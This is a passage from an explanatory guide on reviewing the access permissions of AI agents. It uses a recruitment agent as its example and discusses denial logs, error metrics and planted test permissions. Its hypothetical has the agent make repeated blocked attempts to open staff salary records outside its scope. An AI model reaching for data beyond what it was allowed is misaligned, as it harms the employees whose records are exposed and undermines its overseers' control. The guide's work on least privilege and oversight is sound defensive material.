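These factors lead to different conclusions about the recruitment agent's two undocumented permissions. Handling replies is closely related to sending invitations, and a candidate who asks to move an interview expects the employer to act on the message. The separate address is a safeguard because it keeps the agent away from other correspondence.

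Salary records are different because the employer holds them to pay its staff, who would not expect an agent that reads applicants' CVs to open them. A leak could embarrass people and damage relations between colleagues. Recruiters may need to compare pay demands, but the personnel department could give them a pay range for each vacancy, so the agent doesn't need access to anyone's salary.

A legitimate change can still have legal consequences, because giving a high-risk system a new purpose may count as a substantial modification under the AI Act. The approver should check whether it does before the agent starts the new work.

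### Measuring whether reviews work

There is no standard way to measure whether access reviews work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports that the field lacks agreed criteria even for evaluating the mechanisms that enforce least privilege. It recommends measuring the share of attacks prevented, wrongly denied requests, delays and the burden on users. An employer can apply some of these measures to its access reviews, but most simple figures have more than one possible explanation.

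| Result | Encouraging explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers remove many permissions | They are finding excess access | Engineers keep granting too much |
| Reviewers remove few permissions | Access is already narrow | They approve everything |
| The system denies many attempts | It is stopping misuse | The review removed something the agent needs |
| The system denies few attempts | The agent stays within its scope | Its permissions allow almost anything |
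| No permission is undocumented | Access follows the record | Someone rewrote the record to fit the access |

Reading the log of denied attempts can help show whether a review removed the right permissions. Standard Intelligence recommends logging every attempted action along with any rule that blocked it. Suppose the recruitment agent's log shows 30 denials in the quarter after the review. If 22 were attempts to open salary records, the removal is working, although recruiters still need to learn what the agent may do. If the other 8 were attempts to replace an interviewer who was ill, the review has created some manual work, and the owner can decide whether the protection justifies that work.

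Sanders and Yue measure the two kinds of error separately. They derive a policy from one period and compare it with the permissions people use or try to use in the next:

- legitimate work allowed = permissions used and allowed ÷ all permissions used or attempted
- excess access = permissions allowed but unused ÷ all permissions neither used nor attempted

The employer has to report both figures, because a review that removed every permission would reduce excess access to zero but stop all the work. Both figures still measure use rather than need. The agent's attempt to use the salary permission would lower the first figure, even though blocking it was correct, and the emergency permission would raise the second in any quarter without an emergency.

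Planted errors, which can also test whether approvers are paying attention, avoid this problem. The employer could add ten plausible but unneeded permissions to the list that a reviewer receives, without granting them to the agent. If the reviewer catches seven, the estimated detection rate is 70%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The estimate will also be too high if the planted permissions are easier to spot than genuine excess permissions. The employer should also count how many legitimate permissions the reviewer removes, since someone who rejected the whole list would catch all ten.
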